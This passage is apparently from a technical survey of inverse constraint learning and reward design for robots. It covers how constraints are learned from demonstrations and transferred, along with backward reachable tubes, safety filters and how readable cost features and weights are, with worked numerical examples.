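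Suppose three routes have costs of 1, 2 and 3, and a driver never takes the lowest-cost route in ten trips. Without a constraint, the model gives that route a probability of about two thirds on each trip. Forbidding it makes each of the other routes about three times as probable, and the ten trips together about 57,000 times as probable. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm applies this reasoning to a list of possible constraints, adding in each round the one that rules out behaviour with the most total probability under the model without ruling out any demonstration.

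Choosing constraints by likelihood alone would rule out too much. If all ten trips used the route that costs 2, forbidding the one that costs 3 would make those trips another 23 times as probable, even though the driver may just prefer the lower-cost route. The algorithm therefore stops when the next constraint would bring the model closer to the demonstrations by less than a small threshold, which is a matter of judgement.

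Malik and colleagues, in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), replaced the list with a neural network that marks states and actions as permitted or not. They also replaced the exact sums with reinforcement learning in a simulator, so the method can handle continuous states and doesn't need equations for the dynamics. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, object that such methods usually need a lot of trial and error. If this happens on a real robot, the robot may break the rule it is supposed to learn.

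Kim and colleagues describe the problem as a game in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023). One player proposes a constraint that the robot's current behaviour violates more than the expert's does. The other finds the highest-reward behaviour that satisfies it, and the two take turns. For example, if the robot cuts through a flower bed to save time and the expert never does, the next constraint will forbid crossing flower beds.

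With a single task, this game also tends to forbid everything the expert didn't do. Kim and colleagues address this by using several tasks that share a constraint. If an expert only ever drives from the door to the loading bay, the constraint player can forbid the rest of the warehouse without penalty. If the expert also drives to the office and the workshop, the constraint player has to allow more of the floor.

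### A limit on the average or a limit at every step

The constraints in Kim and colleagues' game apply to averages. The difference from a hard constraint is clearest in symbols. If $c(x_t,u_t)$ measures the violation at step $t$, the two conditions are

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c(x_t,u_t)\Big]\le\beta\qquad\text{and}\qquad c(x_t,u_t)\le0\;\text{ at every step}.$$

They are equivalent if $c$ counts violations and $\beta$ is zero, because the average count can be zero only if there are no violations. They differ if $c$ can be negative. Suppose $c$ is the distance in metres beyond a line and $\beta=0$. Ten steps one metre inside the line would then offset one step ten metres beyond it.

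When a rule limits an average, a demonstration also doesn't prove that the demonstrated behaviour is always allowed. Suppose that going through a busy aisle costs 1, going round it costs 2, and the rule permits the aisle on at most 20% of trips. The best policy is to use the aisle on one trip in five, chosen at random. The 2018 method would mark the aisle as safe if a demonstration went through it, and the robot could then use it every time. Methods for hard constraints are therefore unsuitable if the rule is a budget. Conversely, a learner that estimates a budget from data may leave a small allowance for something that should never happen.

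### When is this just inverse reinforcement learning?

Average limits also allow a simplification, which Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth point out in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The usual methods have three nested searches: for the constraint function $c$, for its Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, and for the policy that maximises the reward $r-\lambda c$. If the family of functions contains every positive multiple of each of its members, it also contains $\lambda c$, so the separate search for $\lambda$ is unnecessary. The problem is then to find a single penalty $p=\lambda c$ for which the best policy under $r-p$ resembles the expert's, which is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward known. Hugessen and colleagues report that the simpler version matched or beat earlier methods on a set of simulated control tasks.

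This is a good argument against unnecessary machinery when there is only one task. With several tasks, the function $c$ is shared but each task has its own multiplier, so a single penalty can't replace them all. Even in the demonstrated task, a penalty may not determine how often the planner should take each route. In the aisle example, a penalty of 1 makes both routes cost 2, so taking the aisle on every trip has the same average cost as taking it on 20% of trips.

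### Learning the cost and the constraints together

Most of these methods assume a known reward or cost. Liu and colleagues warn that when both the cost and the constraint are unknown, different combinations of the two can explain the same demonstrations.

The point that travels in two hops and stops at $x$ on the way is an example. Let the cost be $ax^2+b(g-x)^2$, where $g$ is the goal, and suppose the demonstrator stops at 0.4 when the goal is 1 and at 0.5 when the goal is 2. Two explanations fit exactly:

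| Explanation | Stop for $g=1$ | Stop for $g=2$ | Stop for $g=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a:b=3:1$, and $x$ must be at least 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| $a:b=1.5:1$, and $x$ must be at most 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

One explanation has a lower limit and the other has an upper limit. A third demonstration with the goal at 3 would distinguish between them.

In *Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task*, Menner, Worsnop and Zeilinger (2019) take the convex hull of all the recorded states and controls and treat each face as a candidate constraint. They then solve the KKT conditions for the cost weights and the multipliers together, which is a convex problem if the cost is linear in its weights. They keep a candidate if its multipliers sum to more than a chosen threshold, and drop it if the sum is zero, because the trajectory would have been the same without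 that constraint.

They demonstrate the method on a simulated pendulum whose motor can produce at most 5 newton metres in either direction. In two-second recordings that began in the first 0.96 seconds, the motor reached 5 newton metres, the multipliers were positive and the method kept the limit. In later recordings, the largest torque was below 5, and the method correctly dropped the limit. It recovered the cost weights closely in both sets of recordings, whereas a version without candidate constraints got them wrong in the early ones. The motor never reached its limit in the other direction, so the method found no evidence for that limit.

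Menner and colleagues then applied the method to three people moving one end of a jointed object while a robot moved it around. An optimal control model with limits on shoulder movement predicted individual movements with low error. But the method is too narrow for robots among obstacles. Chou and colleagues point out that it can only find convex constraints from a fixed list of candidates, and the free space around an obstacle isn't convex. Noise can also shift a boundary drawn around the data. If one torque reading comes out as 5.2, the candidate limit moves to 5.2, and the readings at 5 no longer touch it.

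*Jointly Learning Cost and Constraints from Demonstrations for Safe Trajectory Generation* (Chaubey, Verdoja and Kyrki, 2024) first identifies the cost by isolating the effect of constraints on parts of the demonstrations, then uses that cost to find the constraints. In the two-hop example, an analyst who knows that no limit affected the stop at 0.5 can use it to get the ratio 3:1. This ratio predicts a stop at 0.25 for the goal at 1, so the actual stop at 0.4 reveals a lower limit. But an analyst who assumes the other stop was free of any limit gets the second explanation in the table, which both recordings will seem to confirm.

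### Learning without any unsafe data

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues combined the two main ideas of Chou's earlier papers, cheaper alternatives and KKT conditions, for robots whose dynamics are unknown. The reward still has to be known. Their method, Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), works as follows:

1. Train a neural network on the expert's recordings to predict the next state from the current state and control.
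2. Take 24 consecutive steps of a demonstration and make 64 variations by adding random noise to the controls.
3. Use the learned dynamics to predict where each variation leads. Add up its reward, including an estimate of what the robot could still earn from its final state.
4. Keep the variations that score higher than the expert's own controls.
5. Train a second network, the constraint, to give positive (forbidden) values on average along the variations that step 4 kept. On the demonstrations, train it to give values of zero or below and to come close to satisfying the KKT conditions.

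The robot never has to carry out the variations, so it violates no constraints while learning. Zhang and colleagues prove that every variation kept in step 4 contains a violation if the expert is globally optimal and the dynamics and the estimate of future reward are exact. If a kept variation contained no violation, the robot could follow it, continue in the best permitted way, and earn more reward than the expert, which would contradict the expert's optimality.

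These conditions don't hold in practice, so Zhang and colleagues checked the kept variations against the true constraints of five simulated walking and running tasks. Depending on the task, between 92% and 100% of the variations contained a violation. This is encouraging, but they applied the true constraint to states that the learned model had predicted, so the check doesn't show whether a real robot would have reached those states. The noise was also large, and the model had learned only from the expert's behaviour. Even where the expert's control is zero, about 60% of the noisy controls hit the motor's limits. In one task, violations were common anyway, since 74% of the states in a comparison set of suboptimal behaviour broke the constraint.

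When the form of the constraint is known, the KKT part can work without the variations. Zhang and colleagues estimated one unknown number in each of four tasks, using one demonstration per task. They got a squared obstacle radius of 64 exactly right and estimated another as 0.048 instead of 0.04. For two robots that had to stay in front of a line at −3, they got −2.98 and −2.05. The last estimate is well off, but it is on the safe side because it forbids ground that is allowed. ICSDICE, a 2024 method by Quan and colleagues that learns from expert data plus data that may contain violations, put the same line at −3.99, which would let the robot go almost a metre too far.

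For constraints of unknown form, Zhang and colleagues first used four mazes. They scored each learned map by dividing the overlap between the true and predicted unsafe regions by their combined area. CF-KKT averaged 0.71 and ICSDICE 0.43. The test always counted the 15% of the maze with the highest constraint values as unsafe, so no method had to work out how large the forbidden region was.

In the walking and running tasks, the constraint network had to set that threshold itself. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 1,000, in which the trained robot broke the rule.

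| Simulated robot and rule | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, limit on forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Four-legged, limit on joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| One-legged hopper, limit on foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Two-legged runner, must not cross a line behind it | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Two-legged walker, limit on forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

CF-KKT had fewer violations in every task, although the results for the runner and the walker varied a lot between repetitions. Its rewards were higher than ICSDICE's for the second and third robots and about 10% lower for the first. The claim that it needs no unsafe data applies only to learning the constraint. To train the final policies, Zhang and colleagues also used 200,000 steps of suboptimal behaviour, after removing the steps that the learned constraint marked as unsafe.

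The network needed both sources of evidence. With the variations alone, it ranked states well from safe to unsafe, but it set the threshold so low that it rejected every step in the suboptimal data. With the KKT terms alone, it was too permissive in four of the five tasks. With both, it came closest to the true proportion of permitted steps, but for the hopper it still accepted only 24% of the steps, while the true constraint allows 45%.

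The KKT terms are also a loose version of the full KKT conditions, which link each step to the next through the multipliers of the dynamics. When Zhang and colleagues trained with these links, the calculation broke down numerically in two tasks and the reward collapsed in the others, so they treat each step separately. They list this as a limitation of the method, along with its need for a known reward. When they replaced the true reward with a learned one, violations for the second robot in the table rose from 15 to 89 steps. Also training the learned reward to match the true reward's slopes reduced this to 67, but that requires knowing the true reward.

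## Do learned constraints hold for new tasks and new machines?

A car travelling at 10 m/s needs 10 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s², and 20 metres if it brakes at 2.5 m/s². A careful driver of the car with weaker brakes will therefore never do 10 m/s with a wall 15 metres ahead. If we learn a constraint from her trips, that combination of speed and distance will look forbidden, because it would have saved her time and she never used it. But it is safe for the car with stronger brakes, which would stop with 5 metres to spare.

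### The failure set and the backward reachable tube

In control engineering, the *failure set* contains the states in which the machine has already broken the constraint, such as a car touching a wall. The *backward reachable tube* contains those states and every state from which the machine can no longer be sure of avoiding them, whatever it does. Two cars that differ only in their brakes have the same failure set, but the car with weaker brakes has a larger tube.

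For a car with speed $v$ and maximum braking $a$ at a distance $d$ from the wall, the gap left after an emergency stop is

$$V=d-\frac{v^2}{2a},$$

and the tube consists of the states where $V$ is negative. At 10 m/s and 15 metres, $V$ is 5 for the first car and −5 for the second.

The tube also depends on possible disturbances. If a slippery patch might reduce the first car's braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 12.5 metres to be sure of stopping, so its tube grows even though the wall hasn't moved. Most machines have no simple formula for $V$. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes it on a grid of states, assuming that the controls are chosen to avoid failure and the disturbances are chosen to cause it. Like other grid methods, it becomes impractical when there are many state variables.

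### Why constraint learning finds the tube

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, argue that inverse constraint learning generally recovers the tube rather than the failure set. They start with a lemma about two experts who maximise the same reward, one of whom must avoid the failure set and the other the whole tube. The first expert must also avoid the tube, because entering it would lead to failure in the worst case. The second also avoids the failure set, because the tube contains it. Both experts therefore have the same best policies, and no number of perfect demonstrations can show which constraint an expert was following.

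The lemma leaves both sets as possible explanations. The main theorem shows that an idealised learner picks the tube. It covers one round of Kim and colleagues' game between a constraint player and a policy player, which runs as follows:

1. Find the best policy with no constraint, including a bonus for random behaviour. Because of the bonus, this policy visits every state at least occasionally.
2. Compare it with an expert who has the same bonus but obeys the constraint. She visits every state outside the tube and none inside it.
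3. Train a classifier to tell the two sets of visits apart. If $\rho_0(s)$ and $\rho_E(s)$ are the shares of time that the policy and the expert spend in state $s$, the best possible score for that state is $\log(\rho_0(s)/\rho_E(s))$.
4. Forbid the states whose score is infinite.

Suppose the unconstrained policy spends 0.2% of its time at 10 m/s and 15 metres from the wall. If an expert in the car with better brakes spends 0.1% of her time there, the score is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, and the state stays allowed. An expert in the car with worse brakes spends no time there, so the score is infinite.

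The theorem depends on step 2, which assumes that the expert's data cover all the safe states. If she never uses the right-hand lane, the states in that lane get an infinite score too, even if they are safe. The randomness bonus ensures full coverage in theory, but Qadri and colleagues accept that this is difficult to guarantee in practice. Using several tasks helps, because a state then only has to appear in the demonstrations for one of them.

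### Testing the theory on two simulated cars

Qadri and colleagues simulated two cars that had to drive around a circular obstacle with a radius of 1. Each car rolled forward at a speed of 0.6 unless its controls changed this, and disturbances could push it at up to 0.6 along each axis. Both cars had the same limits on how fast they could turn, but the agile car could change its speed by up to 1.5 and the less agile one by up to 0.7. When facing the obstacle, the agile car could therefore back away at 0.9, which was faster than any disturbance could push it, while the other car could back away at only 0.1.

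Simulated experts who knew the obstacle's location supplied about 200 demonstrations with varied starts and goals. Qadri and colleagues learned a separate constraint for each car, then compared it with that car's tube, which they computed on a grid of 8 million states. The learned constraints looked similar to the tubes. The less agile car had the larger tube, and the agile car's tube nearly matched the obstacle. They suggest that earlier researchers often used agile systems like this one, which would explain why their methods seemed to recover the failure set.

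The numerical evidence is harder to interpret. Qadri and colleagues support the theory with a chart of the accuracy, precision, recall and F1 score of both learned constraints, averaged over three training runs. But according to the caption, these scores compare the learned constraint with the true *failure set*. If so, the theory predicts many false alarms for the less agile car, and a high score would be evidence against the theory. The caption may be wrong, but until someone scores the constraints against the tubes, the main evidence is that pictures of the two look alike. Qadri and colleagues attribute the classification errors to gaps in the demonstrations. They stopped at about 200 tasks because each one requires training another policy.

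The experiment also enforced the learned constraint with a large penalty, while the theory assumes a strict limit. This probably made little difference with the rewards the experimenters chose, but larger rewards in another task could outweigh the penalty.

### Safety filters built from learned tubes

Knowing the tube helps on the machine that supplied the demonstrations, because a controller that stays out of the tube doesn't have to work out stopping distances. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) use this to build a safety filter, which corrects another controller's commands only when they are dangerous.

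The filter relies on a *control barrier function* $B$, which is positive in safe states and may fall only as fast as

$$\dot B\ge-\alpha B.$$

For a robot that can stop instantly, $B$ can be the distance to the obstacle. With $\alpha=1$ per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 m/s from 2 metres away but only 0.5 m/s from half a metre, so it never reaches the obstacle. At each moment, the filter selects the permitted command closest to the main controller's command.

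Yang and Sibai learn a constraint by comparing the expert's states with those that a filtered controller visits. They label simulated states as safe or unsafe with this constraint, and train a neural network on the labels to act as $B$. The method requires the machine's dynamics and a reference controller that can do the task but ignores safety. The table compares filters trained on these learned labels with filters trained on the true ones.

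| Simulated system | Collisions, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Goal reached, learned labels | Goal reached, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop instantly | 0.0% | 0.0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car with a fixed speed | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

The learned labels worked well on the first three systems but not on the quadrotor, which has six state variables. The safety filter still allowed collisions in 17% of quadrotor runs, which is too many, though two earlier methods did far worse, at 66% and 75%. Part of the problem was a training shortcut that searched a coarse grid of possible controls. Without the shortcut, collisions fell to 9.3%.

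The experts for the first robot mostly drove close to the obstacle, so the demonstrations rarely covered the open space further away, and the learned constraint forbade that space too. The results were also very sensitive to the threshold score above which a state counts as unsafe, and Yang and Sibai used values from 0.3 to 0.6 for different systems. They suggest choosing the threshold on validation data, but counting collisions in that data requires knowing the failure set, which the method is not supposed to need.

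### Moving a constraint to another machine

Qadri and colleagues didn't test either car with the other's constraint, so their conclusions about new machines rest on reasoning, not on an experiment. The braking example is a good way to check those conclusions.

Suppose the car with better brakes inherits the other car's constraint. It has to stay outside the larger tube, which limits its speed to $\sqrt{5d}$ when it could safely drive at $\sqrt{10d}$. At 15 metres from the wall, that is 8.7 m/s instead of 12.2. The inherited constraint is safe but makes the car about 30% slower than necessary at every distance. It can also leave the planner with no permitted plan. If the car starts 15 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, it is in a forbidden state, although it could easily stop.

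In the other direction, the car with weak brakes is given a tube that is too small for it. By the lemma, this should do no harm if the planner models the weak brakes and plans over the whole future. It will then start braking 20 metres from the wall, even if the constraint forbids only distances below 10 metres at that speed. But if it plans only half a second ahead, the car covers just 5 metres in that time at 10 m/s, so the constraint doesn't affect the plan until the wall is 15 metres away. Even with full braking from there, the car hits the wall at 5 m/s. To be safe, the planner has to look at least 4 seconds ahead, which is how long this car takes to stop. An engineer could instead require every short plan to end in a state from which the car can still stop, but that means working out the new car's own tube.

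Qadri and colleagues argue instead that, in one such case, a constraint learned on a moderately agile machine would make a less agile one overcautious. This seems wrong if the first machine can do everything the second can. The more agile machine's tube then lies entirely inside the less agile machine's tube. From any state outside its own tube, the less agile machine can stay outside that tube forever, so the inherited constraint never forbids anything it could safely do.

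They also propose learning one constraint from each of several machines and forbidding only the states that every constraint forbids. For the two cars, this gives the smaller tube, which still extends well beyond the wall. The proposal should work better with machines that are agile in different ways. If one can brake hard and another can swerve, a state from which either could escape is no longer forbidden.

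They also suggest learning the constraint from features that don't depend on the machine's dynamics. If the constraint can depend only on position, the braking problem disappears. Even the car with weak brakes sometimes creeps to within a metre of the wall, which shows that this position is allowed, so the learner can't forbid it just because the car never went there at high speed. The boxes that Chou and colleagues fit to furniture and buildings are constraints of this kind. With such constraints, the new machine's planner has to calculate stopping distances itself, so it still has to look far enough ahead.

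### New rewards on the same machine

A learned constraint can fail on a new task even if the machine stays the same. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares explicit constraints with Hugessen and colleagues' simplification, which stores the constraint as a correction to the reward. A small change in the rewards can outweigh this correction, just as a longer detour outweighed the learned penalty in the warehouse. An explicit ban on the unsafe state would still hold after the same change.

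Yue and colleagues prove that a learned hard constraint keeps the robot away from a forbidden action in a new environment if that action offers more reward than the expert's behaviour in both the old environment and the new one. The requirement on the old environment is a serious limitation, because if a forbidden aisle was never a short cut on the old errands, the robot may drive through it on the first errand where it is one. The guarantee does not hold for limits on an average, because a violation at one step can be offset at others.

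Explicit constraints may also need more data. Yue and colleagues derive upper bounds on the number of samples, and the bound for explicit constraints is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For $\gamma=0.9$, it is about 100 times larger. The extra samples are used to estimate which actions would have done better than the expert's. Since these are upper bounds, they don't prove that the gap is this large in practice.

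In tests on four small grids, learning a reward correction was faster than learning explicit constraints in the original environments. Yue and colleagues then raised the rate of random moves from 5% to 10% and the reward for reaching the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15. Policies based on the corrected rewards broke the constraints, while those based on the explicit constraints had no violations and earned about as much reward as the expert. We would expect this when the reward grows and the correction doesn't, so the test confirms the mechanism but gives little idea of how often real tasks change this much.

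Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, use a method that doesn't rely on the reward. It allows a new policy only if its average features are a mixture of the demonstrators' averages. Suppose one safe demonstrator averages 4 seconds of speeding and 1 second near people per trip, and another averages 0 and 5. A policy that averages 2 and 3 lies halfway between them, so it satisfies any limit on a weighted sum of the two features that both demonstrators satisfied. Lindner and colleagues prove that this rule guarantees safety, which inverse reinforcement learning can't do. The guarantee holds whatever the new task rewards, but it covers only averages, and the method can be very cautious. For example, it wouldn't allow a policy that averages 0 and 0, because that isn't a mixture of the two demonstrators' averages.

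### Separating the task from the constraint

Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, learn a reward by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, then split it into a task reward and a constraint. An engineer lists the features that define the task, such as the positions of a tray and its goal. The method finds the task reward that explains as much of the expert's behaviour as possible from these features alone, and the rest of the learned reward becomes the constraint. For a new task, the engineer supplies a new task reward, and the robot recomputes the multiplier on the constraint rather than reusing the old one. The limit on constraint cost is the highest value at any step of the demonstrations, although the formula for the new policy enforces it only on average.

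In one test, similar to the robot arm with the cup of tea, a simulated tray had to carry an object without letting it tilt by more than 15 degrees. Jang and colleagues learned the constraint from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, then tested it in 6,000 environments with three kinds of object. Their method succeeded in up to 89.1% of cases. Three of the other methods performed about equally well when the starts and goals resembled the demonstrations, but their success rates fell sharply with new objects.

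A new object balances differently, so this was partly a test of new dynamics. The constraint could carry over because tilt means the same thing for every object, which fits Qadri and colleagues' suggestion about features. The robot still had to learn a new policy for each new object, and could drop the object while learning. For a physical version with a T-shaped object, Jang and colleagues built a motorised mechanism to put the object back on the tray. They report that the arm carried the object successfully but give no success rate.

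### Rules about what comes first

Some rules depend on the order of events. If a robot has to avoid the blue area until it has visited the green one, the demonstrations will include visits to the blue area, so a constraint that applies to one state at a time can't forbid the area. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns such rules as formulas in *temporal logic*, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. A genetic algorithm combines and mutates formulas, keeping those that every demonstration satisfies and that many of the robot's own trajectories break. The robot then learns a policy that obeys the best formula, and the two steps alternate.

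Cho and colleagues compared this with three methods that learn numeric constraints, including Jang and colleagues' reward decomposition, and with two kinds of inverse reinforcement learning. Two of the four tasks involved visiting or avoiding coloured areas. The others were wiping a surface and inserting a peg into a shallow hole. The new environments had different layouts, surfaces or tilts. In the peg task, the hole tilted by at most 10 degrees in training and by 45 or 90 degrees in the test.

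In the new environments, the temporal-logic method had the lowest violation rate on all four tasks. Every other method broke the true rule in more than 85.9% of runs on every task, except for an inverse reinforcement learning method on wiping, which had a modest violation rate largely because it often got stuck at the start. These figures are weaker evidence about transfer than they seem, because the numeric methods also had high violation rates in the training environments, where they couldn't represent the rules either. The rates also count any run that broke the rule at even a single step.

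Even the temporal-logic method broke the true rule in 63.3% of the peg insertions, though usually only slightly. Cho and colleagues attribute these violations partly to the policy training, which uses a Lagrange multiplier and can accept some violations in exchange for more reward. To check the formulas separately, they took one learned formula per task and looked only at runs that fully satisfied it. For the peg, 11.2% of these runs broke the true rule. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from the robot violating the learned formula rather than from errors in the formula, although a single formula is weak evidence for how much each contributes.

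## Why is it hard to write cost features that people can read and check?

Most of the methods so far leave the engineer to write the features. A good set of features must include everything the expert cares about, and the robot must be able to compute it in new settings with the sensors it has there. A person who reads the features and their weights should also be able to predict roughly what the robot will do.

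Features can easily meet some of these demands and fail the others. A camera image contains almost everything the expert could react to, and the robot can always take another, but nobody can make sense of a list of weights on pixels. A feature like "the customer's comfort" is easy to understand, but no sensor measures it.

### Four attempts at "do not crowd the customer"

Suppose a robot arm serves drinks across a bar and must not crowd the customer. The obvious feature is the time its hand spends within half a metre of the customer. Crossing a metre of that space takes 2 seconds at 0.5 m/s but only half a second at 2 m/s, so the planner can lower the cost by rushing past the customer's face. The smallest distance between hand and customer doesn't reward speed, but it is the same whether the hand passes for a moment or hovers for a minute. Both features also penalise the robot for reaching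 towards the customer to serve the drink, so with a high enough weight, it leaves the glass out of the customer's reach.

The engineer could penalise the speed of approach instead. Adding up this speed over time doesn't work, because the total is the distance covered. Moving from 1 metre away to half a metre away gives 0.5, whether it takes a quarter of a second or ten seconds. Squaring the speed first gives 1.0 for the fast approach and 0.025 for the slow one. But a hand that has stopped adds no further penalty, even if it stays 10 centimetres from the customer's nose.

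Direction matters too, since people mind a hand in front of them more than one at their side. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, use a feature of this kind:

$$\phi=\max\Big(0.3-\sqrt{\Delta x^2+(\Delta y/3)^2},\;0\Big),$$

where $\Delta y$ is the hand's distance in front of the person and $\Delta x$ its distance to the side, in metres. The feature is 0.1 when the hand is 60 centimetres in front of the person or 20 centimetres to the side. Because the formula squares $\Delta y$, it is also 0.1 when the hand is 60 centimetres *behind* the person. The two directions are fixed in the room, so if the customer turns to talk to a neighbour, the larger zone is no longer in front of them. Correcting this requires knowing which way the customer is facing, which may be easy in a laboratory and hard in a dark bar.

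The formula also ignores height. A hand directly above the customer's head gets the maximum value of 0.3, even if it is reaching for a shelf two metres up. Using three-dimensional distance instead would miss a glass of red wine 60 centimetres above the customer's head, because it is outside the half-metre limit. Neither version accounts for the robot's elbow.

A cost function that combines all these features needs at least four weights and several distances, and it still makes no exception for the moment when the robot serves the drink. Each feature is readable, but few people could predict the arm's path from the whole list. Bobu and colleagues suspect that people would not know how to teach a robot something as abstract as comfort.

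### Where the effect of a missing feature goes

If the expert cares about something that isn't on the list, the inference attributes its effect to whichever features vary with it. Suppose the operator who carries the tea cares a little about the person and a lot about his laptop. Her cost is

$$\text{length}+0.2P+1.4L,$$

where $P$ is the number of seconds near the person and $L$ the number of seconds above the laptop. The analyst has no feature for the laptop, which stands in front of the person in every recording, so that each second near him includes half a second above the laptop. Then $L=0.5P$, and her cost is equal to $\text{length}+0.9P$.

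The analyst therefore infers a weight of 0.9 and concludes that the demonstrator would go 90 centimetres out of her way to spare the person one second, when the true figure is 20 centimetres. The weight fits every recording perfectly, but at a table where the laptop is somewhere else, the robot will take long detours around the person and carry the tea straight over the laptop.

The inferred weight can even have the wrong sign. If the laptop is at the other end of the table, so that $L=1-0.5P$, the inferred weight is $0.2-0.7=-0.5$, and anyone who reads it will think that the operator likes to bring hot tea close to people.

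Software can detect some missing features. When a person pushes Bobu and colleagues' robot to correct it, the software calculates the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If the person pushed much harder than that, she was probably trying to change something else, and the robot asks her to teach it a new feature. The software's confidence that the known features explain the push is inversely proportional to the difference between the squares of the two pushes. For a push of size 5, this confidence is about 24 times lower if a push of 1 would have been enough than if 4.9 would have been needed. This check wouldn't help with the laptop in front of the person, because pushing the arm away from one is an efficient way to push it away from the other.

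### Terrain that nobody thought of

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example of a missing feature. An engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt paths, so she trains a system to recognise these and writes a reward based on its output. The robot then comes to a field of lava. The recognition system was not trained on lava and produces a meaningless output, so the reward for crossing is arbitrary and the robot may drive in.

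Alice wrote her reward by hand, but the proposed solution borrows from inverse optimal control. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as *evidence* of what she wants, which is reliable only for the environments she had in mind. If her true weights are $w$, they assume that she writes the weights $\tilde w$ with probability

$$P(\tilde w\mid w)\propto e^{\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi},$$

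where $\tilde\phi$ contains the average features of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in the training environment, and $\beta$ says how good she is at designing rewards. There was no lava in that environment, so the lava entry in $\tilde\phi$ is zero and her choice gives no information about the lava weight. The robot draws a sample of weights that fit the evidence and plans for the worst of them. If the sample includes lava weights of −10, 0 and 10, a short cut over two squares of lava counts as −20, and the robot goes round.

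One way to do the calculation is to work out how the robot would behave in the training environment under Alice's reward, treat that behaviour as $\beta$ demonstrations, and run maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on them. The same caution therefore makes sense for costs learned from real demonstrations. If a feature never varied in the recordings, its fitted weight comes from the regulariser or the starting value, but the list of weights doesn't show this.

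In the harder tests, the robot received 50 numbers for each square of a simulated grid, none of which directly indicated lava. Robots that planned with uncertainty avoided lava much more successfully than robots that took the reward literally. But every method did worse when the reward used a classifier that first labelled each square as grass, dirt or target, because the classifier often labelled some lava as target. The labels are much easier to read than 50 raw numbers, but they omit the information that would have shown that lava was unfamiliar.

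A robot that plans for the worst avoids everything unfamiliar, including the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. Its choices can also depend on where an engineer arbitrarily set a feature's zero. Suppose all the features are shifted so that one of two actions has a value of zero for each feature. That action is then worth zero under every set of weights, so the robot will choose it unless the other action is better under *all* of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues deal with this by comparing each plan with a reference, such as the average feature values in training.

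The method also needs features whose weighted sum can express the true reward. If the features were the colour values of each square, probably no weighted sum would come close. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, still uses rewards written as weighted sums of features specified in advance. Another follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment and combines them, which reduced the burden on designers and improved the results. This helps with the trade-offs between known features, but the designer still has to think of the relevant features, such as lava.

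### Why readable weights can mislead

Even a complete list of weights is easy to misread, first because the size of each weight depends on its units. With a weight of 1 per metre of path and 0.7 per second near the person, the two features seem to matter about equally. In centimetres and milliseconds, the same weights are 0.01 and 0.0007, and path length seems to matter about 14 times as much as time near the person.

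Bobu and colleagues put their features on a common scale so that the weights show relative importance. But the weights then depend on the range used for scaling. When time near the person is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a weight of 0.7 per second becomes 1.4 if the original range was 0 to 2 seconds and 14 if it was 0 to 20 seconds, although the robot behaves the same either way.

Weights are also hard to interpret when features vary together. One of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robots had two sensors that gave the same reading on every training square. Weights of 1 and 0 on the two sensors led to the same behaviour there as weights of 0.5 and 0.5, or 3 and −2. A reader who sees the last pair may think the second sensor detects something bad. In the test environment, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass, so the split between the weights affected the robot's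 behaviour.

The planner can also respond to a weight in a way the reader didn't expect. Suppose the arm has to cross one metre of space near the customer because there is no way round. The cost has a weight $w$ on the time this takes and a weight $k$ on squared speed, added up over time. At a constant speed $v$, the crossing costs

$$\frac{w}{v}+kv,\qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad v=\sqrt{w/k}.$$

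With both weights at 0.7, the arm crosses at 1 m/s. A manager who thinks it is crowding the customers might raise $w$ to 2.8, and the arm will then pass them at 2 m/s. She understood the feature, but she would have had to solve the planning problem to predict the effect.

### Are constraints easier to read?

Constraints are probably easier to read than costs. Anyone can check whether a trajectory keeps a cup within 15 degrees of upright without knowing the other limits, whereas a cost weight of 0.7 means little without the other weights.

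The advantage can remain even with a fairly large number of parameters. Chou and colleagues' simulated bartender had a constraint with 15 parameters, but five of them described the furniture, and someone could check those in a real bar with a tape measure.

Now suppose the constraint is an upper and a lower limit on each of an arm's seven joint angles. There are only 14 numbers, each as clear as the limit on lean, but a reader can't tell from them whether the hand can pass over a customer's head, because the hand's height depends on several joints together. Even in an arm with just two links, each a metre long, raising the upper arm 60 degrees above horizontal puts the hand 0.87 metres above the shoulder if the forearm is level, and 1.73 metres above it if the arm is straight.

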